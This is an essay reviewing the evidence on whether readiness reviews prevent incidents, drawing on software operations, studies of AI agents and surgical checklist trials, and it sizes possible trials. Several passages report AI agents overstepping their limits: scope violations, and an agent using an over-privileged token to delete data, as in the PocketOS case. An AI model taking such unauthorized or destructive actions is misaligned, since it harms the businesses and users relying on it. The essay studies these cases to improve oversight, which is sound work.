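Cusick's *Architecture and Production Readiness Reviews in Practice* (2013), one of the most detailed accounts, describes the Corporate Legal Services division of the publisher Wolters Kluwer. The division reviewed its larger projects twice. The early review, called a Production Readiness Exploration, took place during analysis, alongside an architecture review. It was non-binding because the design could still change. Developers filled in a checklist and told the support team what load, storage and network connections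 they expected.

The later review, the PRR, took place during final testing, and projects had to pass it before going live. The division had built its checklists from experience, adding questions when something went wrong in production.

In the first half of 2012, the division carried out 55 of these binding reviews. Most were for small support releases. Specialists in databases, systems and application support read each completed checklist online and voted on whether they needed a meeting. They called meetings for 10 releases and handled the other 45 without one. Cusick gives examples of what the meetings uncovered:

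- Nobody had reviewed some of the database queries.
- The system diagrams didn't show changes to the platform.
- The team hadn't written the rollback scripts it needed.
- The plan for deploying and running batch jobs had to be reworked.

One of the early reviews also found that an outside partner had not supplied solid requirements.

These were real defects, and the division could insist on repairs, but they differed greatly in the harm they could have caused. An outdated diagram does no damage by itself, though it may mislead someone during an outage. The unreviewed queries might have run without problems. A missing rollback script matters only if the release fails, but then it could turn a short interruption into a long one.

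Cusick doesn't report how many incidents followed the 55 releases or how many the division had before it introduced the reviews. The paper also has no comparison group of similar releases that skipped the PRR. If two of the 55 had caused incidents, readers couldn't tell whether the reviews had prevented eight others or none. Cusick concludes that the PRR can't catch every mistake but tends to eliminate the common problems on its checklist.

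*A Global Operational Readiness Review Process: Improving Cloud Availability* (Cusick, 2022) describes an ORR at a large global IT organization. The process has a checklist, automated support and a dashboard that shows executives the status of releases in progress. The paper also compares the process with Google's launch checklist, but its abstract gives no figures for availability or incidents.

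Even a clear improvement in availability would be hard to attribute to reviews, because companies often adopt several practices together. *Achieving and Managing Availability SLAs with ITIL Driven Processes* (2017) describes an organization that added availability reporting, problem management, capacity planning and security as its processes matured. Any of these could have reduced outages.

*Production Readiness Reviews* (Alves, 2025) draws on experience at several companies. Reviewers asked teams how they had configured timeouts and circuit breakers, which stop a program from repeatedly calling a failing service. Teams very often admitted that they had kept the defaults without considering the service they were calling, and they often changed the settings after being asked. This is good evidence that asking a specific question can lead a team to fix a weakness.

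The developers generally decided whether to act on the risks that reviewers found. Alves describes reviews before large commercial events as largely successful because they either found blind spots or confirmed that services were well prepared. By that standard, a review that missed a serious defect would also have seemed successful, at least until the event.

### What Google and AWS have published

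Google and AWS are well placed to measure the effect of reviews because they have run them for years and keep records of their incidents. AWS states that ORRs help it achieve "shorter, fewer, and smaller incidents", but it gives no numbers, even in its conclusion, where it says that it inspects and revises the process so that its effectiveness can be measured. The customer in its example, AnyCompany Retail, is fictional.

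Google has published how many launches its reviewers handled, but not how many incidents they prevented. Kirsch writes that a common checklist helped make review results reproducible. This consistency is useful because a team's launch shouldn't depend on which reviewer it gets, but reviewers who agree with one another can still miss the same defect.

The most useful figure from AWS would be how often a cause already on its checklist leads to another incident, because AWS designed the ORR to prevent such repeats. The number of findings teams fixed and the change in incident rates after a service's first review would also help. DORA's survey can't provide these figures because it didn't separate readiness reviews from other kinds of approval.

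### Studies of AI agents

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to compare incidents involving agents that had a readiness review with incidents involving agents that didn't. The closest studies measure performance before launch or examine past incidents without a comparison group.

In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 cases in which an agent reads a patient's record and answers an audit question. For each system, they looked for the rule that would reach a target reliability with the least human review, then froze that rule and tested it on new cases. Two systems had almost the same accuracy when working alone, 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach a 76% reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the other only 29.6%, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 cases. A careful pre-launch test can therefore reveal differences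 in staffing needs that an accuracy score doesn't show, but it can't show how many mistakes will harm patients after launch.

*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) tests a readiness score built by Bousetouane's own company. The score combines an agent's test behavior with the quality of its instructions and tools, its compliance evidence and its governance. Bousetouane scored 12 agent configurations and then gave them a new set of adversarial tests, which four passed and eight failed. Of the 32 possible pairs of one passing and one failing configuration, the passing one had the higher score in 31, and the other pair tied. This gives an AUC of 0.98 out of 1, a measure of how well the score ranks passing configurations above failing ones.

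A much simpler rule than the full score sorts all 12 configurations correctly. The ones that passed were exactly those with the fuller instructions, tools and guardrails and any model except the smallest. This rule is easier to see after the fact, but because it works, the experiment provides little evidence that anyone needs the full score. Bousetouane also warns that failure rates on deliberate traps don't predict failure rates in production.

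Ng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, surveyed 52 documented AI incidents and classified each by the kind of control outside the model that could have prevented or mitigated it. They knew how each incident had ended, which makes a missing safeguard much easier to identify. They also looked only at failures, so their survey can't show how many harmless agents the same controls would have obstructed.

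*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) also lacks a comparison group. It examined 480 incidents and found basic preparations, such as monitoring and response plans, missing in more than 93%. If similar systems without incidents lacked them just as often, the preparations would have made no visible difference.

In the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), a survey commissioned by the agent security vendor Zenity, 47% of respondents reported a security incident involving an agent in the past year. Splitting such figures by whether a company reviews its agents wouldn't show whether reviews prevent incidents, because companies with more agents probably have both more incidents and more reviews. A Proofpoint survey, as summarized by State of AI, found AI-related incidents at 50% of organizations with AI security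 controls, against 42% of all organizations. The controls probably didn't cause the extra incidents, since companies may buy them after an incident, and better monitoring also reveals more incidents.

### The surgical checklist

Surgery has much better data on a similar question, because many hospitals introduced the same checklist and they record deaths whether or not anyone used it.

The World Health Organization (WHO) surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through before anesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, the team confirms the patient's identity and the procedure, and checks that the patient has received any antibiotics needed. The original study, published in 2009, compared results at eight hospitals around the world before and after they introduced the checklist. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and complications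 from 11% to 7%, according to Healthy Debate's *Safe surgery checklists*. In the four hospitals in high-income countries, complications also fell significantly, but the drop in deaths from 0.9% to 0.6% could have been due to chance.

A before-and-after study can't separate the checklist's effect from the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime. Surgery was already becoming safer, and the patients in the two periods may have differed.

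Ontario provided a far larger test. From July 2010, the province required hospitals to report publicly how often they used the checklist. *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014) compares the three months before and after adoption at 101 hospitals, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and complications fell from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

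The checklist may still have reduced deaths. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of death ran from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase, so a halving of deaths, as in the WHO study, is very unlikely, but a smaller benefit is quite possible. If the fall of 0.06 percentage points was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths in three months.

Critics blamed the way Ontario introduced the checklist. The researchers, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), note in their own commentary, *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, that almost all the large community hospitals later reported using it in 99% or 100% of operations. Such figures may mean little, because hospitals in Alberta also reported nearly 100%, but observers found that staff had completed the checklist properly in only 41% of operations, according to Healthy Debate. Alberta then audited its hospitals every month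 and sent them the results, and by 2014 the audited figure was above 90%. A company that counts completed readiness forms could be misled in the same way.

Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a national safety program and had much better results. In a 2019 debate in the BMJ, *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?*, Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande cite a 39% fall in surgical deaths there. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a systematic review, gives the same study's figure as 36.6%. The death rate fell by 0.003 percentage points a year before the program, 0.069 while hospitals were introducing the checklist, and 0.019 afterward. Patients who didn't have surgery saw no similar improvement, so better hospital care in general is a less likely explanation. But other parts of the safety program may account for some of the decline.

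Haynes and Gawande argue that the checklist works when hospitals get time and support. They point to South Carolina, where deaths fell 22% at hospitals that completed a program of coaching and team training. Their opponents in the debate, David Urbach and Justin Dimick, reply that the state as a whole showed no effect and that hospitals able to finish such a program differ from the rest. They make the same objection to a Dutch study, in which deaths at the hospital didn't fall significantly but patients with fully completed checklists had less than half the odds of dying. Teams are most likely to skip the checklist in emergencies, when patients are already at greater risk.

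This selection bias would also make readiness reviews look more effective than they are, because a team with time to complete a review properly probably has time to test its agent properly too. Haynes and Gawande accept that study results may partly reflect teams' readiness to improve, but argue that even motivated teams need tools.

Randomized trials could separate these explanations, but *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes only two. In India, researchers randomly assigned 700 patients to surgery with or without the checklist. Fewer patients died in the checklist group, but the overall complication rate was no different. The surgical teams knew which patients were in which group, and they may have carried habits learned with the checklist into operations without it.

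In Norway, two hospitals introduced the checklist to five surgical specialties in random order. Complications fell significantly, but deaths did not. The researchers excluded the 25.6% of operations in the checklist group in which staff hadn't followed the checklist, which reintroduced selection bias.

The checklist probably helps when teams really use it, though how much is uncertain. Requiring teams to report that they used it seems to help much less.

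### How an agent launch differs from an operation

An automatic check before each risky action is closer to a surgical checklist than a readiness review is. A surgical team uses its checklist with each patient in the room, whereas a readiness review happens once, before an agent takes thousands of actions, and a supplier may change the model a month later.

Deaths are also much easier to count than agent failures. Hospitals record a death whether or not the team used the checklist, but a company may never notice an agent's wrong refund. A good review improves the logs, so reviewed agents could appear to fail more often because people notice more of their failures.

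Other differences favor readiness reviews. A surgical checklist depends on busy people following it every time, but a reviewer can require a payment cap that software enforces on every refund. Where reviews lead to limits like this, their effect could be larger than the surgical results suggest. Researchers can also rerun the same agent under different conditions, which they can't do with a patient.

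### How large a trial would need to be

Suppose 2% of agent launches lead to a serious incident without a review, and reviews reduce this to 1%. A trial would randomly assign launches to the two groups. The standard approximation for the number needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the incident rates without and with reviews. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level (the chance of reporting a difference when there is none), and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power (the chance of detecting the difference if it is real). With rates of 0.02 and 0.01, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 launches per group. The expected number of serious incidents would be around 46 in the group without reviews and 23 in the group with them.

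The number needed is very sensitive to both the incident rate and the size of the effect:

| Rate without review | Rate with review | Launches needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | about 430 |
| 2% | 1% | about 2,300 |
| 2% | 1.5% | about 10,800 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | about 23,500 |

The same formula helps explain Ontario's result. A study would need nearly 300,000 operations per period for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the Ontario study had about 108,000 per period.

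A company that launches 20 agents a week would need more than four years to reach 4,600 launches, and the models would change several times by then. Several companies would therefore have to pool their launches and agree on what counts as a serious incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds that organizations define, monitor and report AI incidents inconsistently. A trial could define a serious incident beforehand as, for example, a loss above $10,000 or an unauthorized change to live data that takes more than an hour to reverse. Both groups would need the same monitoring, and the people classifying incidents shouldn't know which agents had a review.

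The researchers should also keep every launch in its original group. Dropping teams that skipped their assigned review would repeat the Norwegian trial's mistake. An agent that reviewers block will have no incidents because it never runs, so the researchers must also record the delay and lost work.

Launches from the same team tend to succeed or fail together, so each provides less information than an independent launch would. If researchers randomized whole teams with 20 launches each, and the correlation between launches within a team were 0.05, they would need 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95, times as many launches as they would if launches were independent, or about 4,500 per group.

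No responsible company would randomly assign agents that can delete customer data to go without review. A trial of such agents could instead compare two kinds of review, such as an outside review and a self-assessment, with the same technical limits in both groups. The difference between the two would probably be smaller than the difference between review and no review, so the trial would have to be even larger.

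### Cheaper ways to find out

A company that plans to introduce reviews anyway can do so in stages. With 12 teams, it could draw lots for the order and have two teams start every two months. *Developing a framework for the ethical design and conduct of pragmatic trials* describes this stepped-wedge design, in which every group eventually gets the new practice. Comparing teams that have started with those still waiting in the same month helps separate the effect of the reviews from that of a new model. *Clinical Efficacy of Combined Surgical Patient Safety System* describes a simpler version, in which a Norwegian hospital added further checklists in three departments without randomizing the order. This is easier to arrange but gives weaker evidence, because the departments that go first may differ from the others.

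Staggering still leaves too few serious incidents, so teams could instead measure something more common, such as wrong refunds in a random sample, or a specific failure that the review is supposed to prevent. Calgary's hospitals had four operations on the wrong part of the body in each of three years. According to Healthy Debate, their head of surgery later reported none since the hospitals adopted the checklist in 2011. At the old rate, there would have been only about a 2% chance of going even one year without such an operation. This is one surgeon's report, with no comparison group, but an effect on a targeted failure can be visible when an effect on total deaths isn't.

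**Seeded defects** would directly test whether reviewers find problems. Someone outside the review team could plant faults in copies of real launch applications, such as a token with too much access or a backup the agent can delete. Including some copies without planted faults would also measure false alarms. If reviewers caught 30 of 40 planted faults, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate would run from about 60% to 86%. A company could get this result within weeks.

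Researchers could use a copy of the live system to test whether fixing a defect prevents harm. They could leave a powerful token where the agent can find it, set up a credential mismatch like the one at PocketOS, and run the agent 200 times. They could then remove the token and repeat the runs with the same tasks. The difference in the number of deletions would estimate the effect of removing the token under those conditions. This would be far better evidence than a list of defects found, though it wouldn't show how often real agents meet those conditions.

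A company could test its review checklist by blind scoring past launches. It would collect the pre-launch documents for 50 agents that later had incidents and 50 similar agents that didn't, remove any hint of the outcome, and ask reviewers which agents the checklist would have stopped. The company would have to use its own records, because public incident reports rarely contain enough detail about an agent's access.

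Two people should score each case independently, and the company should check their agreement with a measure such as kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) shows why percentage agreement isn't enough. For two categories of response to AI incidents, access management and societal impact assessment, coders agreed in 96% and 93% of cases. But kappa was 0.87 for access management and only 0.61 for societal impact assessment, where coders mostly agreed that the category didn't apply.

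When serious incidents are rare, even a checklist that looks useful in testing can mostly stop agents that wouldn't have caused one. Suppose reviewers using a checklist would have stopped 35 of the 50 agents that had incidents and 10 of the 50 that didn't. If only 2% of launches lead to a serious incident, then at the same rates, reviewers would stop 14 of the 20 dangerous agents in 1,000 launches and 196 of the 980 others. Only one in 15 of the stopped launches would have led to a serious incident.

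### What it costs to prevent one incident

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) states that failures found in staging are "orders of magnitude cheaper to fix" than failures found in production. The claim appears in its checklist as a reason to test, without measurements. It may well be true of a fault that would have wiped a live database, but a company also pays to review agents that have no serious faults and to fix faults that would never have done harm.

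If reviews reduce serious incidents from 2% of launches to 1%, they prevent one incident per 100 reviews. At $5,000 per review, including the cost of delay, the company spends $500,000 to prevent one incident. That is well worth it if a typical serious incident costs $5 million, but not if it costs $50,000.

Whether a review is worth the effort therefore depends heavily on its type. Wolters Kluwer's specialists cleared most releases without a meeting. Alves recommends two reviewers and typically holds two to four sessions with the development team. One of Google's full PRRs could take four engineer-quarters or more, though that included training and improvements to the service. At that rate, 100 reviews would take at least 100 engineer-years. To justify doing this for every agent, a company would need to have very expensive incidents or a much larger reduction in them.
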